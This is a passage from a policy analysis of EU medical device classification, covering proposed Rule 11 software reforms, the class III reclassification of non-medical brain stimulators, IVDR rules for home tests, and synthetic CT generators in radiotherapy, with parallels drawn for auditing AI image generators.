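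- to class IIa for one in a non-serious situation, or if the output is meant to drive care in a serious situation or to inform care in a critical or serious one

The Commission probably meant to keep the table from the guidance and change only two cells, moving software that drives or informs care in a non-serious situation down to class I. The wording doesn't do this, because it leaves out "treat or diagnose". Without those words, "in a non-serious situation" covers every program for a mild condition, including those that only inform, and puts them all in class IIa.

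Because of the same omission, a program that only informs doctors about a critical condition fits the description for class IIa but may also fit the one for class III. The strictest applicable part of a rule applies, so the program could end up in class III. The Commission can't have wanted this, since the reform was meant to avoid unnecessary rises in class. Alkhayat called it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" and invited suggestions. Printing the table in the regulation would be a simple remedy.

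The proposal would also let a notified body approve a plan for future changes, and the maker could then make those changes under it. This part may matter more to companies that update their software often. Al-Faruque notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already uses such plans, mostly for software. They would spare AI companies a separate approval for each planned update, which is reasonable if the plan sets limits and somebody later checks that the company kept to them.

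### COCIR's objections

*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) is an especially detailed criticism from COCIR, the European trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy, health IT and electromedical equipment. COCIR argues that, for the reason given above, class I would still contain no software under the new text, even though the rule opens with that class. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also warns in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) that the design of Rule 11 risks systematically pushing software into higher classes.

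COCIR also objects to how the IMDRF distinguishes "inform" from "drive". The IMDRF's definition of "inform" mentions both gathering information and offering options, and it isn't clear whether a program has to do both. If it does, the many programs that deliver a single conclusion without offering options would all count as driving care.

Under the current rule, the distinction rarely matters much, because software of either kind usually needs a notified body. If the reform opened class I to some of this software, the choice between the two words could determine whether anyone outside the company checks the product. COCIR points out that a maker could describe its software as "informing clinical management", and that stated purpose would then determine the class. Two programs that do the same thing could end up in different classes because their makers described them differently.

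The objection is striking because it comes from a trade association whose own members could use the loophole. Established companies do have an interest in closing it if they have paid for certificates and compete with newcomers that haven't. The argument is still convincing, and the skin app's reappearance as a patient management tool supports it.

COCIR also finds the phrase "risk of causing" unclear. The risk could come from the output, the disease or what a doctor does next, and a strict authority could raise a product's class because of a very unlikely chain of events. COCIR also wants to delete "confers a clinical benefit" because it thinks the phrase would bring in accessories that other rules already cover. It accuses the Commission of relying on the IMDRF's 2014 paper, although the forum published a newer one in 2025 that gives less weight to "inform" and "drive" and more to practical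 control and oversight.

### Oversight by a health professional

COCIR would replace the two disputed words with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Its rule gives these classes:

| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

A program that calculates insulin doses for patients at home would be in class IIb, or class IIa if a professional oversaw its use. Software that helps a radiologist find signs of colon cancer in a scan would be in class IIa. An app that predicts migraines would be in class I whether or not a doctor oversaw its use.

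This test depends on the deployment setting, which the existing rule mostly leaves out. The same program gets a lighter check where a trained person can catch its mistakes and a stricter one where nobody can. An auditor can apply the test by asking, for example, whether a doctor sees the output before anyone acts on it, has time to review it and can reject it. Those questions are easier to answer than whether a program informs or drives.

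However, COCIR's definition of oversight is too generous. It accepts a professional "in the loop", who approves each dose or exercise, but also one "on the loop", who monitors the software's performance over time, for instance on a dashboard. Either kind would bring software for critical conditions down from class III to class IIa. A dashboard may show after some months that a program misses too many melanomas, but that is too late for the patients whose melanomas it has already missed. Software should drop two classes only if someone reviews each output before anyone acts on it.

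COCIR's text also leaves the wording problem unsolved, because whether the output is "intended to be used" with oversight depends on the purpose the maker states. A company could write in its manual that a doctor must confirm every result and still sell the app to people who have no doctor at hand. But that claim is easier to disprove than a claim to be merely "informing" care, because anyone can open an account and see whether a doctor ever appears.

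Even an attentive reviewer can catch only visible errors. A radiologist who reads a program's suggested diagnosis next to the original scan can compare the two. If software has altered the scan itself, the radiologist may not be able to tell whether a small shadow comes from the patient or the program, or whether the program has removed one. If a rule for image generators gives credit for professional oversight, that credit should depend on whether the reviewer can also see the original.

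The proposal suits COCIR's members. They make imaging and radiotherapy equipment and sell mainly to hospitals, where professionals review most outputs, so much of their software would land in class IIa even when it deals with strokes or cancer. The higher classes would mostly go to apps that patients use on their own, which often come from other companies. COCIR is still probably right that unsupervised use is riskier.

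COCIR would prefer a version with no class III, but says it kept the class in its main proposal to ease negotiations. In the version it prefers, all software for critical or serious situations would be in class IIb, or in class IIa with oversight. COCIR notes that EUDAMED, the EU's device database, listed only three software products in class III, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. But companies may avoid class III by describing their software's purpose differently, so the low number doesn't prove that no software belongs there.

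COCIR's other, stronger argument for this version is that Class III generally requires a clinical investigation, while a large set of old scans with known outcomes may provide better evidence about diagnostic software. That would justify a different kind of test, but hardly a lower class.

### The skin app under all three texts

The class of Dermanostic's app would depend on the text and on which skin problems the maker names. The table assumes a dermatologist reviews every case, as in the original app.

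| Text | Purpose covers all skin changes, including possible melanoma | Purpose limited to mild conditions such as acne |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11, as the Hamburg court read it | At least IIa | At least IIa |
| Commission's proposal | IIa if the app only informs the doctor, IIb if it drives care, III on a literal reading | IIa |
| COCIR's main proposal | IIa | I |

The court only had to decide whether class I was high enough. It left open whether class IIa was high enough, given that a missed melanoma can kill and a correctly diagnosed one leads to surgery. Under the guidance's table, the app would stay in class IIa if it only gathered information for the doctor, but would rise to class IIb if the adaptive questionnaire counted as driving care in a critical condition.

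Of the three texts, only COCIR's would take the app out of outside control if its purpose were narrower. Patients often can't tell which kind of problem they have, and someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless blemish might upload a photograph of it to an app for mild conditions. The dermatologist might notice the mistake, but no notified body would have checked the app that delivered the photograph.

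Under both proposals, Dermanostic could also revive the argument it lost in Hamburg. The current rule covers software that "provides information", and the court held that this doesn't require the software to generate anything. The English versions of the proposals instead say "generate an output", so Dermanostic could argue that patients produce the photographs and the answers, and that its app generates nothing. The court might reply that a structured medical history is an output of the app, but "generate" favours Dermanostic more than "provide" does. The court might also doubt that forwarding a photograph "confers a clinical benefit", wording that COCIR would delete. If the app fell outside Rule 11 for either reason, it would probably be in class I under the general rule for active devices.

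The Commission probably did not want to overturn the Hamburg judgment by changing a verb. If legislators want to keep photo-forwarding apps in class IIa, they should add "or transmit". If they don't, they should exclude such apps explicitly and specify how much sorting or selecting of data an excluded app may do. Image generators would not benefit from this ambiguity, because they plainly generate an output.

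### Where Parliament and the member states stand

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the reform (European Parliament, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, 2025). RAPS reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, so the committee's version probably still includes a rewritten Rule 11 in some form.

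TÜV-Verband criticised the Council's position for lowering the safety requirements for AI. It would rather see lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality and safety than lower requirements for everyone. Until the two institutions agree on a final wording, the current rule applies, and courts outside Hamburg can interpret "provide" differently.

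## Brain stimulators: the same device in a higher class outside medicine

A headset that sends a weak current through the skull is in class IIa or IIb if its maker sells it to treat depression, but in class III, alongside pacemakers, if its maker sells it to improve concentration. The Commission created this difference in December 2022 and later explained it partly by noting that people outside medicine can use such products without professional supervision. This resembles auditing an image generator more strictly in some deployment settings than in others.

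### How the devices work

Both main techniques change brain activity without surgery. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an operator holds a coil against the scalp and sends short, strong pulses of electricity through it. Each pulse creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and sets off a current in the tissue below, which can make nerve cells fire. Transcranial electrical stimulation (tES) is much weaker. It passes a current of around one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, which makes nerve cells slightly more or less likely to fire. The version that uses direct current is called tDCS.

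Doctors increasingly treat mental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation. The European Science-Media Hub's *The use of non-invasive brain stimulation for mental health and more* (2023) also mentions neuroenhancement, the attempt to improve memory or learning in healthy people. A transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) machine is bulky and expensive, but a transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) device fits into a headset that a company can sell online. Results vary, and *Non invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, a review of the evidence, links reproducible outcomes to the equipment and the skill of the operator, who is usually the customer when the headset is bought online.

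### Products without a medical purpose

Device law normally applies only if the maker states a medical purpose. Annex XVI of the MDR extends the law to certain other products that work like medical devices and carry similar risks. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Annex XVI Products* (2023) lists six categories, including coloured contact lenses, wrinkle fillers and brain stimulators. Makers of these products can't avoid the MDR by leaving out the medical claim.

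The entry for brain stimulators covers equipment that uses electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields. The brain stimulation researchers Antal, Sack and colleagues point out in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (2025) that the entry leaves out newer methods such as ultrasound. The Commission can update the annex, but Casus Consulting (2026) reports that the Commission plans no changes until the reform of the MDR is adopted. A company could therefore sell an ultrasound headset for concentration outside device law, while an electrical headset for the same purpose is in the top class.

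Annex XVI did not assign its products to classes. Rule 9 puts devices that deliver energy as a therapy in class IIa, or IIb if the energy is potentially hazardous. Improving a healthy person's concentration isn't therapy, so a headset for that purpose fell under the default class for active devices, which is class I according to Baker McKenzie (2022). The versions that people were most likely to use alone would therefore have had the lightest check. In practice they had no check under the MDR, because it applied to Annex XVI products only once the Commission had adopted common specifications (binding technical requirements) for them, which it did on the same day as the reclassification.

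### From class I to class III in five months

In July 2022, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain asked the European Commission to move non-medical brain stimulators to class III. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the six countries' letters had the same content.

The states had little information about accidents. *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices* (Antal, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues, 2024) quotes the states' explanation that these products had been outside the reporting system for medical devices. Most of the reports the states did receive concerned burns from high-intensity radiation equipment, another Annex XVI category. The states invoked the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before a risk is fully proven.

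The Commission published its draft on 11 August 2022 and took comments until 8 September. Some respondents suggested class IIb, to match the medical versions. National experts nevertheless agreed on class III, and the committee of member states approved the draft on 13 October. Implementing Regulation 2022/2347, which appeared on 1 December, put hair-removal equipment in class IIa and other high-intensity equipment for skin treatment in class IIb, so the Commission did distinguish between the Annex XVI products.

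The European Commission (2022) listed possible side effects of brain stimulators, ranging from skin irritation and headaches to seizures and "atypical brain development". It reasoned that currents and fields penetrate the skull and change brain activity, that these changes can last, and that unintended effects "may be difficult to reverse". It concluded that the products should be in class III. All of this reasoning would apply equally to a stimulator in a hospital.

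According to the record of the European Ombudsman's inquiry, Commission representatives said they had to consider every possible risk carefully because people can use these products without a health professional. They added that the MDR requires products without a medical purpose to present little or no risk. The second point is sensible, since a patient may accept headaches in exchange for relief from depression, while a healthy student gets no such benefit. But it mainly concerns how much risk an auditor should accept, and an auditor can apply a lower limit in any class.

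### Five sources against thousands of papers

The six states had supplied ten sources across all their requests, and the Commission considered five relevant to brain stimulators. Antal, Sack and colleagues examined each one.

| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Law article, 2014 | Argues for the same rules for medical and non-medical stimulators, in class II |
| Policy paper, 2014 | A version of the law article for general readers, by the same authors |
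| Experiment on healthy volunteers, 2013 | Repeated tDCS had stronger, no or opposite effects depending on the timing; the only side effect was slight itching |
| Ethics report, 2014 | Recommends treating non-therapeutic stimulators like therapeutic ones |
| Survey of 227 Americans, 2018 | Respondents generally opposed making enhancement by tDCS available to children; it has no safety data |

None of these sources reports serious harm, and three argue against the difference in class that the Commission introduced. The list of risks closely resembles a passage in a 2012 essay that speculated about what might happen if researchers stimulated the wrong area of a child's developing brain. The states did not cite that essay. The 2014 law article warned of changes that "may become difficult to reverse", but only if a device was poor or used incorrectly. The Commission's regulation contains nearly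 the same phrase without that condition. If the phrase came from that article, the Commission turned a warning about poor or misused devices into a general statement about all of them.

By 2020, researchers had published more than 7,000 papers on tDCS and 13,000 on TMS. The states' list omitted the main safety reviews of 2016 and 2017. Antal, Sack and colleagues put the risk of a seizure from TMS below 0.03 per cent and found only isolated serious incidents in several thousand sessions of the two techniques. Tingling, itching, tiredness and headaches were common with tES. In one tDCS study with 131 participants, 15 per cent reported headaches after real stimulation and 9 per cent after sham stimulation.

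These numbers are good evidence that the regulation exaggerated the dangers of the technology, but weaker evidence about the products it reclassified. In most laboratory and clinical studies, trained staff select the participants, attach the electrodes and choose the dose. Even thousands of such studies provide little evidence about the risk to someone who buys a headset and uses it several times a day, ignoring the manual.

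The critics also have interests of their own. Some of the 2024 paper's authors work for manufacturers, and Andrea Antal is on the advisory board of PlatoScience, the Danish company whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. Their objection to the sources is still easy to verify, and the Ombudsman also noticed that most of the sources were old.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the scientific review

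PlatoScience complained to the Ombudsman in January 2023 (case 157/2023/VB). In November 2023, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not checked whether its evidence was up to date. The Ombudsman also criticised the Commission for holding its four-week consultation during the summer holidays without publishing the states' list of sources, so experts couldn't challenge the evidence before the decision. The Ombudsman did not examine whether class III was right.

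The draft drew only 21 replies. PlatoScience counted four about brain stimulators, all highly critical, and saw no change to the draft. *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union* (2024), a legal analysis, says that the EU had addressed a controversial subject "without much attention". The Commission suggested in its reply that low participation by informed experts might signal support, but that argument is poor if everyone who wrote about brain stimulators objected.

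The Commission agreed to consult its Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER). It asked SCHEER to review the states' sources and newer research, including research on medical stimulators, because these work similarly to the non-medical devices and have a similar risk profile. This similarity makes it hard to explain the difference in class by the hardware. The European Ombudsman's *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence it used* (2024) records that the inquiry closed on 25 April 2024 with a "solution achieved". SCHEER needed outside specialists, and the Commission sought, among others, neurologists who had used the techniques and scientists with experience in neuroethics.

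SCHEER's preliminary opinion was open for comments from 1 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 (European Commission, 2025). According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*, SCHEER found strong evidence that magnetic and electrical stimulation are safe under professional supervision and in line with the latest safety guidelines. Information about non-medical use is limited, and SCHEER is concerned about people using do-it-yourself tDCS devices at home without supervision.

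The Commission took five months to raise the class, but four years later SCHEER does not appear to have published a final opinion on the evidence for that decision, and there is no sign that the Commission has changed the class since. A regulator that acts on thin evidence should therefore set a review date when it makes the decision, because a precaution can easily become permanent without one.

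### Does a lack of supervision justify class III?

The preliminary opinion supports the critics about the device but gives the Commission some support about the setting. A trained operator can turn away people at higher risk, such as those with epilepsy, attach the electrodes properly and limit the number of sessions. Antal, Sack and colleagues attribute most skin burns from tES to badly prepared electrodes, and mention a study of home stimulation that ended early because the electrodes were unsuitable. The 2013 experiment found that timing can reverse the effect of tDCS. Antal, Sack and colleagues dismiss the experiment as irrelevant to safety, but this finding is arguably the best support for the Commission among the five sources, because an unsupervised user may choose the timing.

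*Low intensity transcranial electric stimulation* (2025), a safety update endorsed by the European Society for Brain Stimulation, however, found no serious incidents caused by the stimulation and no added risk from home treatment. The finding on home treatment is more useful than another laboratory study, but participants in home trials usually have instructions and someone to call, and people who buy a headset on impulse may have neither.

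Home use and unsupervised use are therefore different things, and neither coincides with non-medical use. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a tDCS device that patients with depression can use at home, as *US FDA approves home-delivered tDCS for treating depression* (2025) reports. Under the EU rules, the class depends on the purpose and stays the same with or without a professional in the room:

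| Stated purpose | Used with a professional present | Used alone at home |
|---|---|---|
| Treating depression | IIa or IIb | IIa or IIb |
| Improving concentration | III | III |

If brain stimulators are put in class III because their use is unsupervised, the top right and bottom left cells should be swapped. A wellness studio with trained staff would use a class III device for concentration sessions, while a patient alone at home could use one from a lower class. Purpose is still a rough indication of supervision, because a doctor may have recommended the medical device. COCIR's idea of asking whether a professional oversees the use would be more accurate, provided someone checks that there is one.

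Companies are usually tempted to make a product sound less medical, as Dermanostic did when it rewrote its app's purpose. Because the boundary depends on purpose, a stimulator company can instead leave class III by making its product more medical. It would need evidence that the product treats a disease. It would also have to drop the concentration claim, because the MDR requires a product with both medical and non-medical purposes to meet both sets of requirements.

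Antal, Sack and colleagues argue that every brain stimulator is a medical device and belongs in class IIa, because the MDR's definition of a medical device includes the modification of a "physiological process". But on that reading the entry for brain stimulators in Annex XVI would have no purpose, and legislators presumably put it there for a reason.

By the test in the 2005 directive on artificial joints, class III is justified only if it deals better with the product's particular weaknesses. A consumer headset's main weakness is that an untrained person may misuse it. A notified body could ask whether the maker has tested the headset on untrained people, limited the current and added a timer that blocks extra sessions. In class III it would check this for every product before sale, and in class IIb only for a sample.

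The common specifications may help more than the class. Makers generally can't rely only on clinical results from medical devices to show that a non-medical product is safe. They have to run clinical investigations of the product itself, which could supply some of the evidence SCHEER found missing. With that requirement in place, class IIb would probably have been the better first step, and the Commission could have moved the products up if incident reports then showed serious harm.

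### How the warning spread to medicine and research

PlatoScience told the Ombudsman that it was worried about medical and research uses, because notified bodies and ethics boards had begun to cite the risks listed in the regulation. It wasn't trying to change the class for non-medical use. The medical versions had stayed in their lower classes, but the warning about lasting changes to the brain was written as if it applied to every stimulator. An ethics board could hardly know that the Commission had been thinking of people who use the devices without supervision.

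Antal, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues report that it is hard to convince an ethics committee that a device is safe when an EU regulation warns of effects that are difficult to reverse. In extreme cases, they write, committees outside medical institutions, such as those in psychology faculties, no longer accept such projects.

These accounts come from people the reclassification affected, and they don't include a count of refused or delayed studies. Some of the delays also come from the MDR's separate rules for studies that use a device outside its stated purpose, which researchers complain about too. The same paper estimates that a German research centre needs about €70,000 to meet the new requirements for a study with 60 participants. Moving stimulators back to a lower class would not remove that cost.

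Even specialists seem to have misunderstood when the new class applies, so a busy ethics board could too. Antal, Sack and colleagues write that a TMS machine moves to class III when researchers use it to study healthy people. The class depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a machine sold for therapy keeps its class in a psychology laboratory. Later in their article, Antal and colleagues acknowledge that the reclassification doesn't directly concern research outside the MDR.

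### Raising the class for one setting

A regulator might want stricter audits for an image generator in a public app than for the same model at a newspaper, where an editor sees every picture before publication. The reason would be sound, but the regulator would need evidence from the app, such as complaints, samples of user requests and results from test accounts. Tests of the model by trained staff can't replace this evidence, just as supervised trials couldn't show how people use a headset at home. If app companies don't have to report incidents, the regulator will have hardly any reports to rely on, as happened to the six member states. The duty to report should therefore start no later than the stricter audits.

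The regulator should also state which problems come from the model and which from the setting. If the model invents details when it sharpens a picture, the warning should reach users in other settings, including any hospital that uses the model for scans. If the problem is that anonymous users can alter photographs of strangers and nobody reviews the results, the warning should name those conditions. A warning that "image generators produce deceptive pictures" would be true in both cases, so a hospital's ethics board could not tell whether it applied to a tool for radiologists.

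## Home and bedside tests: the place of use written into the rule

With brain stimulators, the stated purpose only roughly indicated whether a trained person would be present. Under the EU's rules for in vitro tests, a test's class can depend directly on this. A test that patients carry out themselves is often in a higher class than a laboratory test for the same substance.

### Classes A to D

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), the IVDR, has its own four classes. The European Commission describes them by the risk to the person tested and to public health.

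| Class | Risk to the individual | Risk to public health | Examples | What a notified body reads before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Sample tubes, laboratory instruments | Nothing, except on sterility |
| B | Moderate | Low | Tests for magnesium or stomach bacteria | The file of at least one representative test per category |
| C | High | Moderate | Cancer markers, genetic tests | The file of at least one representative test per generic device group |
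| D | High | High | HIV tests, screening of donated blood | Every file |

In class D, an EU reference laboratory also tests the product's performance, if the Commission has designated one for that type. The maker must test every batch and make samples available to the notified body.

The class still depends on the maker's intended purpose. A syphilis test for diagnosing patients is in class C, but one for screening donated blood is in class D because an error could infect other people. Audit rules for image generators would also need a measure of harm to others, since the person in a picture is often not the person who asked for it.

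The default class is also stricter than in the MDR, where software and other powered devices default to class I. Rule 6 assigns class B to every test that the other rules don't cover, so the maker of a new kind of test normally needs a notified body.

### One protein in three settings

Rule 4 covers home and bedside tests and distinguishes them by who does the testing. Self-tests, which the maker intends for lay people, are in class C, except for tests for pregnancy, fertility and cholesterol, and urine tests for glucose, blood cells and bacteria, which are in class B. Near-patient tests, which health professionals carry out outside a laboratory, are "classified in their own right", meaning that the ordinary rules apply. A test that a nurse carries out in a patient's kitchen is a near-patient test, even though it is done at home.

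White blood cells release the protein calprotectin, and a high level in a stool sample suggests an inflamed bowel. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Classification Rules for in vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* (2024) lists a calprotectin test among its class B examples under Rule 6. A bedside version for the same purpose would also be class B, but a test is class C if patients put the sample on a test cassette at home.

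| Setting | Who carries out the test | Class | File review | Study with intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Laboratory staff | B | A sample of the maker's tests | Not part of a separate review |
| Hospital ward | Nurse or doctor | B | This test's own file, as well as the sampling | Yes, with ward staff |
| Home | Patient | C | This test's own file, as well as the sampling | Yes, with lay people |

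The bedside test stays in class B but gets almost the same extra review as the home test. Its maker also needs the notified body's approval for any later change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, much like the maker of a class III implant. A regulator can therefore add a check for one setting without creating a new class or moving the product to a higher one. For an image generator, the regulator might add one test for a public app and leave the rest of the audit unchanged.

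In the guidance's home example, the patient sends a picture of the cassette to a health professional, who interprets it, but the test is still in class C. This is stricter than COCIR's proposal for software, which would lower the class if a professional oversaw the output. The IVDR's approach seems right here, because the professional sees only the picture and may not notice that the patient used too much stool or waited too long.

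If the patient only collects the sample and posts it to a laboratory, the collection kit is in class A and doesn't count as a self-test. A company can therefore avoid class C by having a laboratory do the testing. Dermanostic only had to reword its app's stated purpose to fall outside a ban, whereas this company would have to move the difficult steps from the patient to the laboratory.

The setting doesn't always affect the class. An HIV test is in class D both on a ward and at home, and blood glucose strips for monitoring patients are in class C in both places. Rule 4 mainly raises the class of tests that would otherwise be in class B.

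### Can lay people read the result?

The maker of a self-test or near-patient test must apply for a separate review under Section 5.1 of Annex IX to the European Union's regulation. The application must include the label, the instructions, studies with intended users, data showing that the test suits the setting and, where practicable, an example of the test. The notified body can demand further testing. According to the Johner Institute, the maker must also register the product in EUDAMED as a self-test or near-patient test.

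A laboratory study may show that a calprotectin cassette detects the protein reliably, but it can't show whether a 70-year-old with poor eyesight will notice a faint line or know what to do if no line appears. Under the IVDR's general requirements, makers must also reduce the risk of users misreading results. Where feasible, a self-test must warn the user if it hasn't worked, and many home tests use a control line for this.

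Pregnancy tests are in class B, but they must go through this review too. Legislators evidently thought a wrong pregnancy result was less dangerous than most other wrong results from home tests, but still wanted proof that people could use the test.

Section 5.1 sets no minimum number of participants and no pass mark. A notified body could accept a small study of young, well-educated volunteers who read every instruction, so the quality of the check depends heavily on who reviews it. Testing with ordinary users is still worth copying. An auditor of an image generator could ask them to sharpen a blurred photograph and then check whether they realise that the program has invented some of the details. A test with experts would probably miss that problem because experts already know to look for invented details.

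### More tests than the auditors could handle

Under the 1998 directive that preceded the IVDR, makers certified most tests themselves. The exceptions, according to a Commission text that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2012, were self-tests and a list of high-risk tests.

MedDeviceGuide, a website about device regulation, estimates that about 80 per cent of tests were self-certified under the directive and that about 78 per cent now need a notified body. BSI, which earns money from certification, estimates that 80 to 90 per cent can no longer be self-certified. These are industry estimates rather than official counts, but both indicate a very large increase in the share of tests that need a notified body.

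Self-tests already had an outside check, so Rule 4 can't have caused most of this extra work. It came mainly from professional tests that had never needed a notified body.

The IVDR began to apply in May 2022, five years after it entered into force, and there still weren't enough notified bodies. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the IVDR and the MDR counted 19 for in vitro tests in October 2025, compared with 51 for other medical devices, and six more applications were pending. It concluded that capacity under the MDR had recovered to about its earlier level, but it was too early to tell for the IVDR. The Commission also blames poor preparation by makers and the pandemic, which took up resources.

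Legislators extended the deadlines for existing tests twice, in 2022 and 2024. High-risk tests now have until the end of 2027, medium-risk tests until the end of 2028 and lower-risk tests until the end of 2029. These extensions come with conditions. DNV's *Class C IVD manufacturers* explains that makers of existing class C tests had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2026 to keep selling them until the 2028 deadline.

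As a result, many tests on sale have not yet been through the new procedure. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that a large share still rely on certificates or declarations under the old directive. This makes it hard to judge how well Rule 4 works. In a survey for the European Commission's evaluation, nine countries reported only three national decisions on disputes between makers and notified bodies about the class of a test, compared with 23 for other medical devices. The difference may mean that the IVDR's rules are clearer, but there have also been fewer opportunities to dispute them.

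The European Commission's reform proposal would reduce file reviews in classes B and C. A notified body might review the file of only one representative test for a device group, a category or a maker's entire portfolio. The Commission's summary lists changes to classification rules only for the MDR, so Rule 4 would apparently stay.

A regulator that required outside audits for most image generators at once could easily end up with the same queue. A more manageable start, modeled on the old directive, would be for the regulator to require outside checks for a short list of high-risk products and for products that lay people use alone, then add others once there are enough auditors.

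### How Covid-19 tests changed class

Rule 1 puts a test in class D if it detects an infection that is life-threatening and has a "high or suspected high risk of propagation". During the pandemic, the MDCG listed SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, as an example. Tests for it were therefore generally in class D, whether a laboratory or a patient used them.

According to Casus Consulting (2025), the notified bodies' association recommended a lower class in February 2024, and the MDCG put the question to an expert panel that July. The panel concluded in the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice from the Medical Device Expert Panels* (2024) that the virus still spread easily but no longer caused a life-threatening disease in the general population. The panel attributed a sharp fall in deaths after May 2022 to the milder Omicron variant and to immunity from vaccines and infections.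 Severe illness now occurred almost entirely in risk groups, such as older people and those with weakened immune systems.

Rule 1 requires both conditions, so the tests no longer belonged in class D. The panel also found that a wrong result usually wouldn't cause death or severe disability in the general population, which was a reason not to put most of them in class C.

The MDCG revised its guidance in March 2025. MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025) reports that self-tests for SARS-CoV-2 are now in class C and all other tests for it in class B. Because the disease no longer puts every test in the top class, the setting affects a test's class again. Team-NB (2025) asked makers with certificates or pending applications to contact their notified bodies about the change.

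The tests and the wording of the rule stayed the same. The MDCG only had to revise an example in non-binding guidance, because the rule depends on facts about the disease. This process was better than the one for brain stimulators, since the regulators asked experts specific questions before changing the class, but it was still slow. By the panel's account, deaths fell sharply after the month in which the IVDR began to apply, but the tests stayed in class D for almost three more years.

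The panel limited its conclusion to "the present time" because nobody could predict future variants. MedTech Europe notes that emerging strains will still be assessed against the class D criteria. A rule for image generators could similarly name a measurable condition, such as how often people mistake a product's pictures for real photographs, and require a regulator to check it every year.

### Why the setting works for tests, and when it fails

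The three main settings for a test are the laboratory, near the patient and the home. The maker usually designs a test for one of them, and the differences are often physical. A home test may come with a simple cassette and a leaflet, while a laboratory test may need an expensive analyser. If the maker states that one product is for both professionals and lay people, the higher class applies, which gives the maker a reason to sell two versions with separate labels.

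It is also usually clear who will read the result of a home or bedside test. A patient or nurse looks at the test cassette once, to make a decision about one person, and then throws it away, so the notified body can ask the maker to study people like that reader. A picture from an image generator may reach thousands of people the generator's maker never had in mind, and they may not know that a program produced it.

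The system is weaker when a professional test reaches lay people. A shop could sell class B calprotectin cassettes online to anyone. If the maker intended them only for professionals, they stay in class B, and no one has to show that a lay person can use them. The buyer may have the same difficulties as someone using a class C home test, but without instructions written for patients.

In its guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group asks for "a clear limitation of use" in the instructions and technical documentation when a foreseeable use would put a test in a higher class. A line such as "for professional use only" may protect the maker, but it does little for a buyer who never reads the leaflet. The maker can't advertise the test for home use without changing its intended purpose. A shop that changes that purpose by promoting the test for home use can take on the maker's legal duties.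 A shop that only lists the product and accepts every order is harder to deal with.

The European Commission's reform would require online sellers to provide the instructions and essential information about the device, so a careful customer could see the restriction before buying. It would be more effective to make sellers check that buyers of professional tests are professionals, at least for tests that would be in a higher class if they were meant for home use. Sellers can do this because each box is delivered to someone. An image generator's maker can check who opens an account but has much less control over who later sees the pictures.

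## Image generators used as medical devices

Radiotherapy departments already use image generators that have a medical device class. The software turns a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan into a synthetic CT, an artificial version of the computed tomography (CT) scan the patient would otherwise need. Normally only a few trained people see the picture, and they know a program made it. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a review from May 2026, reports that several institutions now routinely treat prostate cancer without a conventional CT scan.

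### How a synthetic CT becomes a radiation dose

A radiotherapy machine sends beams through healthy tissue to reach a tumour. To calculate the dose, planning software must account for how much the tissue in the way weakens each beam, which depends largely on the tissue's electron density. A CT scanner gives every point in the body a value in Hounsfield units (HU), about −1,000 for air, 0 for water and 120 to 1,300 for bone. *Dose Calculation on Synthetic CT and Related Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, by Dal Bello, Nella and colleagues, explains that these values rise with electron density, so the software can convert HU into electron density.

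MRI shows soft tissue more clearly than CT, and doctors often prefer it for outlining a tumour. But it contains no electron densities, so software can't calculate a radiation dose directly from it. *SynthRAD2025 Grand Challenge dataset* (2025) gives this as the reason for the interest in synthetic CTs. For the same reason, many hospitals take both an MRI and a CT scan and align them by computer. Gaban, Pisaturo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR‐only radiotherapy*, put the error from this alignment at 1 to 4 millimetres. In their department about 20 minutes pass between the two scans, long enough for the bladder to change shape.

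A synthetic CT replaces the second scan in four steps:

1. The developer collects MRI and CT scans of the same patients and trains a neural network to predict the CT values from the MRI. The Finnish company MVision AI used 485 such pairs for its pelvis model.
2. The hospital takes an MRI scan of a new patient, and the network generates the synthetic CT. This took about six minutes in the study by Gaban and colleagues.
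3. The planning software converts the HU values into electron densities, simulates the beams and calculates the dose in the tumour and the organs around it.
4. Staff check the image and the plan before the machine treats the patient.

Bone is the hardest part, because dense bone and air both look dark on most MRI scans. The network has to infer which is which from the surrounding anatomy and the patients in its training data. If it adds bone that isn't there in the path of a beam, the planning software increases the radiation to compensate for absorption that won't happen, and the patient gets too much. If it omits bone, too little radiation reaches the tumour.

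Both errors occur in practice. Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello (2025), in *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography*, warn that the synthetic CT shows a closed skull after brain surgery that leaves the skull open. Gaban and colleagues saw ribs partly or completely disappear. The missing ribs hardly changed the dose in their study, probably because the machine aims at the tumour from many directions and few beams cross the same rib.

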